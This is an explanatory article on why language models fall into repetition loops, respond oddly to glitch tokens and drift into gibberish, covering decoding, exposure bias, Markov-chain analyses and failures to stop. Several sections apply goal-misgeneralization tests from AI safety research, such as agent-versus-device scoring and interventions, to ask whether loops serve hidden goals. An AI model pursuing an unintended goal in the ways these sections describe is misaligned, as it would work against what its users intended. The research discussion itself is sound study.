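# Repetition loops, glitch tokens and degenerate text: language model output with no apparent goal

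## How language models produce text, and three ways it breaks down

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chat assistants, coding tools and many speech systems run on such networks, and most of what they write reads like the work of a person with something to say. Sometimes, though, a model repeats one sentence until it reaches a length limit, answers a question about a game studio with remarks on curry, or drifts into ungrammatical strings of words, and a reader cannot easily tell what the text is for. Researchers discuss these failures as repetition loops, glitch tokens and degenerate text, the last being a broad term for repetitive, empty or incoherent output.

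### Tokens, probabilities and the choice of the next word

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, word pieces or symbols that the model reads and writes as single units. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Jack is a boy, Jane is a". The tokenizer splits this fragment, and the model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The network's layers transform these vectors and produce, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In this example, the model chooses "girl".

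Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur most often in a sample of text, so a frequent word gets its own token while a rare name is split into several. Li and colleagues examined vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2, 50,257 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and 100,260 for GPT-4.

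Each pass through the network produces one token. *Text Models*, a set of lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), describes the cycle that produces longer text. The system takes the text so far, chooses a next token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. The model's input therefore includes its own earlier output as well as the user's words. No step in this basic cycle deletes a token.

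The rule for choosing the token is called decoding, and it is separate from the network itself. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written *T*, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If the network gives token *w* a raw score *z(w)*, then

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(w′)/T),

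where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as the network produced them. A higher temperature flattens them, and as *T* approaches zero the draw comes close to greedy decoding. The table shows the effect on the fragment about Jane, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of only four tokens.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
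| girl | 91.3% | 70% | 49% | always |
| woman | 7.5% | 20% | 26% | never |
| doctor | 1.2% | 8% | 17% | never |
| spoon | 0.1% | 2% | 8% | never |

"Spoon" has only a 2 percent chance of being drawn, but the model draws a new token at every step. If each step carried a 2 percent chance of a senseless token, a passage of 100 tokens would have about an 87 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Many systems therefore exclude the least probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach some threshold; at a threshold of 90 percent and *T* = 1, only "girl" and "woman" would remain in the table. A University of Washington lecture, *Large Language Models*, contrasts the three rules on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", nucleus sampling with a remark on the city's architecture, and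 unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel", a word salad that a few unlucky draws can produce even when the network has no defect.

### Training, and text unlike the training text

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with suitable replies, so that the model answers a question where it might otherwise have continued with more questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers do not foresee every habit this training produces. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit, a growing tendency to mention goblins and gremlins that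 began with GPT-5.1, and attributes model behavior in general to "many small incentives".

Researchers call an input off-distribution when it is unlike the text a model was trained on. It is hard to say which inputs qualify when the training text includes much of the public web. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on only simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typing errors, so a misspelled word is new to that model. For larger models, how unfamiliar an input is becomes a matter of degree. The same researchers added single-character typos to the questions in MMLU, a standard benchmark of exam questions. With typos in only 5 percent of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.1 to 74.9 percent for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5-thinking-nano,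 a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before its answer, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 percent, although it seemed to register the typo in most of its reasoning traces. The models still answered the exam questions but got more of them wrong, so unfamiliar input does not always produce gibberish.

A model can also reach unfamiliar text on its own. In pretraining, it predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, including any poor choices. One odd token makes the next context slightly odder, which makes another odd token more likely. The mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) defines it as the difference between the probabilities a model gives for the next token after its own output and those it gives after the true text. *SOAR* (2026) credits the idea to 2015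 work by Bengio and colleagues.

The drift can be measured, at least when a stronger model can serve as the standard. *DistillLens* (2026) measures it in a small "student" model that learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student writes *l* tokens freely. At each step, the measure compares the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to the next token, given the student's text so far, and adds the gaps into a total, *R(l)*. It then subtracts *lε(l)*, the error the student would have accumulated over the same length without exposure bias. The remainder is the error caused by the student's own earlier words. For example, if the baseline error is 0.1 per token, it adds up to 10 over 100 tokens. If the measured total is 13, the student's earlier words account for the other 3, an excess of 30 percent. This figure gives the size of the drift, but not whether the text has become a loop,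 nonsense or just duller.

### A loop, a glitch token and a slide into gibberish

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give a clear example of a repetition loop in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model of 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words, and had it use greedy decoding to continue the opening of a passage about a lunar crater. The model produced a sentence about the crater's age, then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence for the rest of the output. Human writers almost never repeat a whole sentence immediately. Such repeats make up about 0.02 percent of Wikitext-103, so the model had very few examples to imitate.

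That model was small by later standards, but larger ones loop as well. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a blogger's catalogue of odd behavior in two large Chinese models, mentions that both could start repeating short token sequences endlessly, even when the conversation contained nothing unusual. This is one experimenter's impression, and the post doesn't say how often it happened.

Glitch tokens cause a different kind of failure. Land and Bartolo, in *Fishing for Magikarp*, define them as tokens that are present in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from the model's training. Such tokens can exist because the tokenizer is built separately from the model's training. Li and colleagues give an example from text-davinci-003. When a user asked about the game studio Nitrome, the tokenizer split the name into two familiar pieces, "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered properly.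 Deleting the space before the name turned "TheNitrome" into a single token that the model could not handle, and it replied with a discussion of curry dishes.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), who first reported glitch tokens, asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the string "StreamerBot" and got "You're a jerk." ChatGPT repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known token on their list, as "distribute". In the DeepSeek catalogue, the question "Who is John Nameeee?" drew answers about John McCain, John the Baptist and others. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a community wiki, lists glitch tokens among the known oddities of many language models.

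A model can produce incoherent text in a situation that would seem ordinary to any user. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) studied speech models that listen and talk at the same time, producing tokens continuously even while the other party is speaking. In one conversation, the model began normally, introducing itself as Alex from the Seattle area. Six minutes in, it was repeating a phrase about going back to "your normal life". At nine to ten minutes it produced no words, and by the thirteenth minute it was saying "core offensive of the core the good blue of the event seven".

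Nothing the human partner said accounts for this, since gibberish also appeared when Kim and colleagues fed the models pure silence. Instead, the state of the model's memory was unfamiliar. The two models the researchers examined most closely, Moshi and PersonaPlex, keep only about the last four minutes of a conversation and discard the rest, including the very first entry. Every test run ended in gibberish when the researchers kept none of the initial entries, but none did when they kept just the first. They attribute this to the training excerpts, which always begin with such an entry, so the models never learned to work without it. They confirmed this arrangement in Moshi's public fine-tuning code, but the details of its pretraining and of PersonaPlex's training are not public. The evidence that the first entry matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it does.

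The three families overlap. Kim and colleagues' conversation went through a loop before it became gibberish. Rumbelow and Watkins found that the glitch token " attRot" also set off a loop, in which the model spelled out letters and kept returning to "b-y-e-l-l-o-w". The labels sort outputs by how they look or what set them off, and two loops may have quite different causes.

### How these outputs differ from fluent error

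Language models also make false statements in fluent prose, a failure usually called hallucination. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from verbatim repetition and from degenerate text, which they define more narrowly than most as output that follows a fixed pattern without strict repetition, such as a sentence repeated with a different name each time. In one test, they asked models to complete a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist who does not exist. A model that invents titles is wrong, but titles are the right kind of answer, and a reader who has never heard of Tanemura cannot tell that they are invented. The reply about curry is also fluent, but it fails differently because it doesn't answer the question about a game studio at all.

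The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. The reply "John McCain" to a question about John Nameeee could be classed as either. Ivgi and colleagues also argue that hallucination, degenerate text and repetition are all fallback behaviors, which a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to continue well. If they are right, very different outputs may share a cause.

### Wrong goal, lost competence, or neither

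AI safety researchers distinguish two ways a trained system can fail in a new setting: goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal, and capability misgeneralization, in which it loses competence. The conversation that ended in "the good blue of the event seven" seems to be a case of capability misgeneralization. The reply "You're a jerk" at least resembles what a model with an unfriendly goal would write, but when Rumbelow and Watkins repeated the request, the model often claimed not to know what they were talking about, which would be surprising if it consistently aimed to insult.

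The crater sentence is harder to classify. Its grammar is faultless, so the model has not lost the ability to write English. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut, copying what followed the same words earlier in the text. They point out that such copying is often right, because names and set phrases recur in long documents. If so, the loop is a useful skill applied where it doesn't help, which seems to be neither the pursuit of a goal nor quite "lost competence". The question for all three families is therefore whether the outputs reflect a wrong goal, lost competence, or neither. The appearance of the text cannot settle this, since an insult looks purposeful whatever produced it.

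## Theory: how to test whether an output serves a goal

A wrong goal is easier to tell from lost competence in game-playing systems, because their behavior is simpler to interpret than text. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, a system that chooses actions, to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

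When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the CoinRun agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had apparently learned the easier of the two. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Running past the coin is goal misgeneralization. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

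### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues needed a way to distinguish these failures using only behavior. They took it from *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by their beliefs and goals. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone, whereas the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the path's shape. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is easier to explain by its goal. A full description of its network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and accounts for much of what it does. A thermostat falls in between, since "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

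In this vocabulary, a system is an agent if a goal describes it better, and a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs does. Definition 2.1 in Langosco and colleagues uses the comparison as follows. A trained system shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average over its behavior there, *p*_agt(τ) is greater than *p*_dev(τ), where

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

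p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

The letter τ (tau) stands for a trajectory, the record of the situations the system met and the actions it took. *R* is a reward function, which scores outcomes and so represents one possible goal. The term *p*_agt(τ | *R*) is the probability that a system pursuing *R* would produce this trajectory. The prior, η_agt(*R*), is the weight *R* gets before anyone looks at the behavior. The sum is over all candidate goals. In the second line, *d* is a device, a fixed rule that links what the system observes to what it does, and the other terms mean the same for rules as for goals. Each line is called a mixture because it averages over many candidate goals or rules, weighted by their priors.

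If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is *p*_agt(τ) / (*p*_agt(τ) + *p*_dev(τ)). The values of *p*_agt(τ) and *p*_dev(τ) are usually tiny, so researchers report their negative logarithms. A lower score means a better explanation, and a gap of 3 means a factor of about 20 between the probabilities. The table gives scores for movements through small grid mazes. The first two rows come from Langosco and colleagues, and the other three come from Orseau and colleagues.

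| Behavior in the maze | Agent score | Device score | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal was in training, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | over 99% |
| Mostly wanders at random after an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 37.48 | 18.01 | under 1% |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 45.55 | 20.09 | under 1% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 144.11 | 141.64 | 8% |

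The researchers constructed all of these movements, so the scores show that the formula gives sensible answers but don't show how trained networks behave. They do suggest a difference between word salad and repetition loops. Random movement produces a near-tie between goal and rule because neither predicts it well, and word salad should resemble it. A repetition loop looks much more like running in circles, which is easy to predict from a simple rule but hard to predict from any of the candidate goals.

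### A repeated phrase under the test

As a hypothetical example of the test applied to text, suppose a model produces a phrase of five different tokens twenty times in a row, 100 tokens in all. Given the first occurrence, one possible explanation for the other 95 tokens is a device that, at each step, copies the token five places back. Another is an agent that earns a reward each time it says the phrase. If each makes an error on 1 percent of tokens, each gives the 95 tokens a probability of 0.99⁹⁵, or about 38 percent. Because the output is equally likely under both explanations, which one is more probable depends on their prior probabilities.

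One of the priors that Orseau and colleagues consider halves an explanation's weight with each extra bit in its description. The goal of producing one particular five-token phrase from this vocabulary takes about 78 bits to specify, while the copying rule only needs the number five, so the copying rule gets far more weight. But the goal could instead be to make the text match whatever stood five places back. That goal names no phrase and is about as short as the copying rule, so the two tie, as in the thermostat example. The copying rule also loses its advantage if the model wrote the first occurrence itself and the test has to explain that too, because the rule gives no reason for those five tokens over any others and so incurs a penalty of about 78 bits.

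A different prior can even make the loop look purposeful. For the mazes, Orseau and colleagues described devices as tables that give the probability of each move in each situation, and treated all possible probabilities as equally likely at the start. After a move has followed the same situation 18 times, this prior gives it a probability of 19/22, or 86 percent, because there are only four possible moves. With 50,257 tokens to choose from, the same formula gives 19/50,275, about 1 in 2,600. The device mixture would barely learn the loop, and the test would attribute the loop to an agent entirely because a prior suited to mazes was applied to a vocabulary. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

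### Blocking the behavior

Another weakness of the test, which a better prior would not fix, is that it considers only what a system actually did. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adjust if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently.

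The worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. A mouse that goes right may want cheese or may have a habit of going right. To find out which, the experimenter can put the cheese mostly on the left and let the mouse learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will then go left. The experimenter could also keep the cheese mostly on the right and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. A mouse that wants cheese should then head left.

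The idea is much older than the mathematics. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James compared Romeo's attraction to Juliet with that of iron filings to a magnet. If a card blocks the filings, they stay pressed against it because their path is fixed, whereas Romeo keeps the same goal and finds another path to Juliet, around or over a wall.

Langosco and colleagues used an intervention of this kind to test what the CoinRun agent had learned. Its behavior fit both "move right" and "move to the wall", so they made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "move right". The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, but this was visible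 in the agent's behavior only after the intervention.

For a repetition loop, an experimenter could set the probability of the next repeated token to zero and see what the model writes instead. If it continues with ordinary text, the repeated phrase alone was sustaining the loop. If it returns to the same phrase a few words later, that is weak evidence of a goal, because the earlier copies are still in its input and a simple copying rule would reproduce them. It would be stronger evidence if the model expressed the same thought in new words or found another way to put off answering the question. The same test applies to the reply "You're a jerk". If the word "jerk" is unavailable, a system that aims to insult should find another insult.

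Even a new route may not show that the model has a goal. If loops are fallback behavior, as Ivgi and colleagues argue, a model may fall into a second loop for the same reason it fell into the first. The experimenter therefore also has to change what the behavior would achieve. For example, if the model is suspected of repeating itself to avoid a hard question, the experimenter could withdraw the question and leave the repeated text in place. A model that was stalling would no longer have a reason to repeat itself, whereas a model following a copying rule would continue.

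A failure to adapt is also ambiguous. A thermostat will not change its behavior if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent under their definition. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because their networks no longer change after training. The CoinRun agent is a likely example, although the agent-and-device test would probably count it as goal-directed. Kenton and colleagues resolve such cases by including the process that created the system. The designer would have built a different thermostat for a different heater, and training in a different environment would have produced a different CoinRun agent. A language model's network is usually fixed in use too, but its user can tell it about a change. If the model could not have learned of the change, its failure to adapt is poor evidence that it has no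 goal.

### Three readings of the same loop

If these checks turn up no sign of a hidden aim, a loop could still defensibly be described as an ordinary capability failure, as something in a third category, or as a success at the only thing the network was trained to do. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define terms precisely enough to compare these descriptions. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if rewording the prompt or training it a little further can get it to do the task well there, and this is quick compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave there in a way consistent with some other goal. When selecting examples, they also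 require that the other goal be non-trivial.

The simplest reading is that degenerate text is a capability failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the phrase "acts incompetently" for capability misgeneralization, and that description fits a model that is supposed to write an article but repeats one sentence until it hits a length limit. In a close parallel, Shah and colleagues took an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order and flipped its view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They classify this as a capability failure, the kind that Langosco and colleagues expect to cause accidents at worst.

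Whether a loop counts as a capability failure depends on how easily somebody can end it. Kim and colleagues prevented their speech models' gibberish by keeping the first memory entry. That returned the models to a familiar setting rather than tuning them to cope with the unfamiliar one, so they do seem to have lost a capability. The lunar crater sentence could be different. If a small change to the prompt makes the model write a normal passage, the model was capable of the task all along by Shah and colleagues' definition. The loop would then not be a capability failure, and it would be goal misgeneralization only if somebody could name a non-trivial goal that it serves.

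That gap is the best argument for a third category. Shah and colleagues count grammar among the capabilities a language model can retain while it fails, and the crater sentence is grammatical. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) considers a broader class of failures, "nonsensical actions that do not further any goal". It argues that language models, before reinforcement learning, are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to some rule. It can return to the same states repeatedly without any purpose, as a planet does in its orbit.

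Hägele and colleagues also offer a way to measure how much of a model's failure lacks a consistent direction. They ask the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a model's tendency to give the same wrong answer, and variance is its inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions and safety questions, and some of these models on programming tasks. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This is good evidence that many failures of capable models do not come from steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

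However, the measure works badly for loops. Greedy decoding normally produces the same loop every time from the same prompt, so the variance is zero and the whole error counts as bias. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, which is the opposite of how the third category describes loops. One of their experiments hints at the problem. They trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Past a certain point, the smaller networks could no longer follow the correct path and stagnated, and their variance fell, which suggests that a system can look consistent just because it is stuck. Bias is also meaningful only relative to a target, such as the correct answer to an exam question, and an open-ended passage about a crater has no single correct continuation.

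Another difficulty with the third category is that a determined observer can usually find a goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When they next asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. After the user replied "6", it answered 8. They say Gopher's goal was to ask at least one question before answering. This fits their definition, but so does a mechanical rule to begin with a question because every example did. Anyone who accepts the goal in Gopher's case needs a reason to reject "say the crater sentence again" as a goal in the crater case. The best reason available is that the crater goal is trivial because it only restates the output, but Shah and colleagues do not say exactly when a goal counts as trivial.

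The remaining reading is that a model in the middle of a loop is behaving consistently with the goal of prediction, in Shah and colleagues' sense. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next token, and if a text has already repeated a sentence ten times, an eleventh repetition is a reasonable guess. The model fails to write a useful article, but pretraining never directly rewarded that.

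This explains why loops continue, but is less helpful in explaining why they start. Immediate repeats of a sentence are so rare in human text that the first repetition is a poor prediction. Predicting text is also different from having the goal of making it predictable. A system with that goal would have a reason to write loops, and Langosco and colleagues mention self-fulfilling prophecies as something a prediction system might produce. But in pretraining the text was already written, so the network could not raise its score by making the text easier to predict. This interpretation is even weaker for chat models, because instruction tuning and reinforcement learning reward suitable answers, and a loop is not a suitable answer.

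Prediction is also too broad a goal to explain why a particular output was a loop. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze where a black hole has replaced the cheese. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it moves, so random movement is as good a way of reaching the hole as any other. Similarly, many different outputs satisfy the goal "write tokens that the network rates as probable", including both a good article and a loop.

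Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and whether it has a goal depends on how finely the observer distinguishes these possibilities. In their view, a goal-directedness score only measures how well a formal model fits the system. Looking inside the network may help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines internal and behavioral evidence, arguing that good behavior becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems grow more capable. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that researchers who study a network's internals must still decide beforehand which systems count as examples of pursuing a goal.

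"Targetless" is therefore a working label for output that no plausible goal explains better than a simple mechanical rule does. The label depends on which goals and rules people have thought to compare. The same caution applies when the label is used for the themes that long conversations between models drift toward. For the crater loop, the copying rule is currently the better explanation. If someone proposed an equally simple goal that correctly predicted what the model would write when the experimenter blocked the repeated sentence, that would be a good reason to withdraw the label.

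## Theory: why text generators cycle, and what networks output far from their training data

A copying rule describes the crater loop well, but it doesn't explain why a model starts to repeat itself. Part of the explanation is that a language model can read only a limited stretch of recent text, its context window. If the window holds *K* tokens and the vocabulary has *T*, there are at most *T^K* different full windows. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to treat a language model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Each state is one possible text in the window.

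Under greedy decoding, each window has exactly one next token. Adding that token and dropping the oldest gives exactly one next window. A generator that never stops must therefore return to an earlier window after at most *T^K* steps, and then repeats the same steps forever.

This argument is correct, but it explains almost nothing about the loops people actually see. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and its window of 1,024, the number of possible windows, *T^K*, is about 10⁴⁸¹⁴. Most of those would be nonsense. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that if only *b* tokens can sensibly follow any given token, the count falls to around *Tb*^(*K*−1). Even with *b* as low as 10, roughly 10¹⁰²⁸ windows would remain.

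A repeat can come well before the maximum. If the next token for every possible window were chosen at random and then kept fixed, the number of steps before the first repeat would typically be close to the square root of the number of states, as in the birthday problem. For GPT-2, that is about 10²⁴⁰⁷ steps. With the same kind of random choices, even a generator that looked at only one previous token would run for about 280 tokens on average before it cycled, whereas the crater model began to cycle after a sentence or two. No state can recur while the window is still filling up, because each step makes the text longer. In an early loop, the model therefore receives a different text at every step and still chooses the same words, so the cause must lie in which tokens it tends to put after which.

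### A loop of two tokens

A small chain shows how such preferences produce a loop. Suppose the next token depends only on the current one. After A, the next token is B with probability 0.6, and after B it is A with probability 0.7. The remaining probability in each case goes to one other token, which leads out of the pair. Greedy decoding therefore repeats ABABAB without end. Sampling goes from A to B and back with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and does so five times in a row with probability 0.42⁵, or about 0.013.

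| Decoding | A to B | B to A | Five round trips in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 60% | 70% | 1.3% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 69% | 84% | 6.8% |
| Sampling, T = 0.25 | 84% | 97% | 34% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 50%, T = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nucleus sampling at this threshold is no better than greedy decoding. B alone has more than 50 percent of the probability after A, and A has more than 50 percent after B, so no other token can be sampled.

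Every row uses the same network with a different decoding rule. A loop that disappears when the decoding rule changes is therefore poor evidence that the network has a goal. Its disappearance is not evidence against a goal either, since random draws would also disrupt a deliberate plan.

In a real model, the probabilities would not stay at 0.6 and 0.7, because a phrase tends to become more probable each time it recurs, as Xu and colleagues measured. *From Self-Attention to Markov Models* (Ildiz, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple case in which the text so far changes the probabilities, a model with a single layer of attention. Attention is the operation that combines information from earlier tokens in a transformer, the standard design for language models. In this analysis, the prompt reweights the transitions of an underlying Markov chain, and the generator can end up sampling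 from only a few tokens. If this also happens in models with dozens of layers, sampling may not always get a model out of a loop.

### Words that are easy to return to

Real vocabularies offer an enormous number of possible loops. To find out which are likely, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, start from a model in which each word depends only on the previous one. They put the transition probabilities in a matrix *B*, leaving out the transitions that end the text. The diagonal entries of *B^k* give the probability of returning to each word after *k* steps. Their index of repetition is

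R = Σ_k tr(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and ζ*n* is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The exponent 2*k* represents two trips around a loop of *k* steps, and the division adjusts for the number of possible paths.

In the two-token chain, if the leftover probability ends the text, ζ*n* is 1 and *R* is 2 × (0.42 + 0.42² + …), or about 1.45. Fu and colleagues call *R* the average repetition probability, but it can exceed 1, so it is an index rather than a probability. Under greedy decoding, every term in the sum equals 2, so *R* grows without limit.

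The researchers then derive an upper bound on *R* that can become very large when some words have high inflow. A word's inflow is the sum, over every word in the vocabulary, of the probability that it comes next. Unlike frequency, inflow counts each preceding word equally, however rare it is. "Francisco" may be frequent in articles about California, but nearly all of its inflow comes from "San". The word "of" can follow thousands of nouns, so it will soon have a chance to appear again after each use. Fu and colleagues conclude that high-inflow words cause repetition and that high-frequency words do not. The bound alone can't establish this, because *R* can be low even when its upper bound is high.

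To test a remedy, they merged word pairs with a high transition probability, such as "involved in", into single tokens and trained a language model on the rewritten Wikitext-103. The table compares this model with ordinary ones. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The last column gives the perplexity of the generated text divided by that of human text, so 1 means the two are equally predictable.

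| Method | Words in a word pair that recurs in the output | Perplexity relative to human text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 91.7% | 0.15 |
| Sampling from the full vocabulary | 15.5% | 7.32 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 90%, tuned temperature | 36.8% | 1.02 |
| Merged pairs, tuned temperature | 28.6% | 1.01 |

Merging reduced repetition while keeping the text about as predictable as human writing. But in one sample, the merged-pair model wrote that a battalion "was involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom" in April 1971, then repeated nearly the same sentence three more times, usually with a different month. Merging had removed the short loop but left a longer pattern, which fits the narrow sense in which Ivgi and colleagues use the term "degenerate text".

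The later paper *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), co-written by Fu, questions whether inflow was responsible at all. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive in the training text worked about as well as the full method, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs did not help. The full method therefore seems to have worked by removing repetition from the training text.

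Greedy decoding isn't a sufficient cause either. When Fu and colleagues trained models to translate between English and German, only 5.1 percent of the words in greedy output belonged to a recurring pair, compared with 3.4 percent under sampling. This is probably because working through the source sentence keeps changing what should come next, while an open-ended passage about a crater has no source text to follow.

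The step from a one-word chain to a full language model is the weakest part of the theory. Fu and colleagues prove that *R* changes little if the transition probabilities at each step differ from the fixed ones by small, independent random amounts that average zero. But earlier copies of a phrase consistently push the probabilities toward another copy, and the theorem does not cover this case, which matters most for loops.

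Experiments with real models also suggest that very short-context chains are a poor guide to how models behave with longer contexts. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) ran greedy decoding from 96 random two-token openings, with each model's context limited to the last two tokens. Depending on the model, between 22 and 70 percent of the runs settled on a single token that predicted itself. With a 16-token context, the share fell to zero for four of the six models and to at most 10 percent for a fifth model. Even with the two-token context, prepending nine tokens from a table of contents raised the share from 21 to 98 percent in one model and lowered it from 51 percent to zero in another. The measure counts only single tokens that repeat, so longer loops may persist with a longer context.

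### Text that never ends

A loop can end at any point if the model produces the end-of-text token, which tells the system to stop. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) shows that the decoding method can prevent this even when the network gives endless text a probability of zero. The paper considers networks whose internal values stay within fixed limits, so the end token's probability never falls below some small value, ξ. If the system samples from the full vocabulary, the chance that the text is still running after *t* tokens is at most (1 − ξ)^*t*. With ξ at 1 percent, that is about 3 in 10 million after 1,500 tokens.

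Greedy decoding never chooses a token with a 1 percent probability if another token has more, so it may never choose the token that ends the text. The same can happen with any rule that excludes low-ranked tokens at each step. Such rules include nucleus sampling; top-k sampling, which draws from the *k* most probable tokens; and beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the best. Welleck and colleagues constructed a network that always ranks the end token last, and with that network, generation never stops under any of these rules. The proof shows only that such a network can exist, so they also tested trained networks.

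The first experiments used two kinds of small network trained on Wikipedia text, with a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Sampling from the full vocabulary always stopped before the limit. Greedy decoding failed to stop in about 12 percent of cases with the simpler network and 1.5 percent with the other. Nucleus sampling at a threshold of 20 percent failed in roughly 0.1 percent of cases with each. A later test used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, further trained on Wikitext-103. With greedy decoding, 37.9 percent of its continuations reached a lower limit of 500 tokens. For greedy decoding to run on like this, some other token only has to rank above the end token at every step.

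The researchers also built networks in which the probability of the end token rises with every step. This reduced GPT-2's failures to zero but raised its perplexity on real text from 20.9 to 27.3. The design guarantees an ending but doesn't prevent repetition. One of the smaller networks, continuing a sentence about the poet Du Fu, wrote "the Order of the Order of the" and "the Republic of the Republic of the" several times before it reached "the British Empire" and stopped.

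### The best guess without seeing the input

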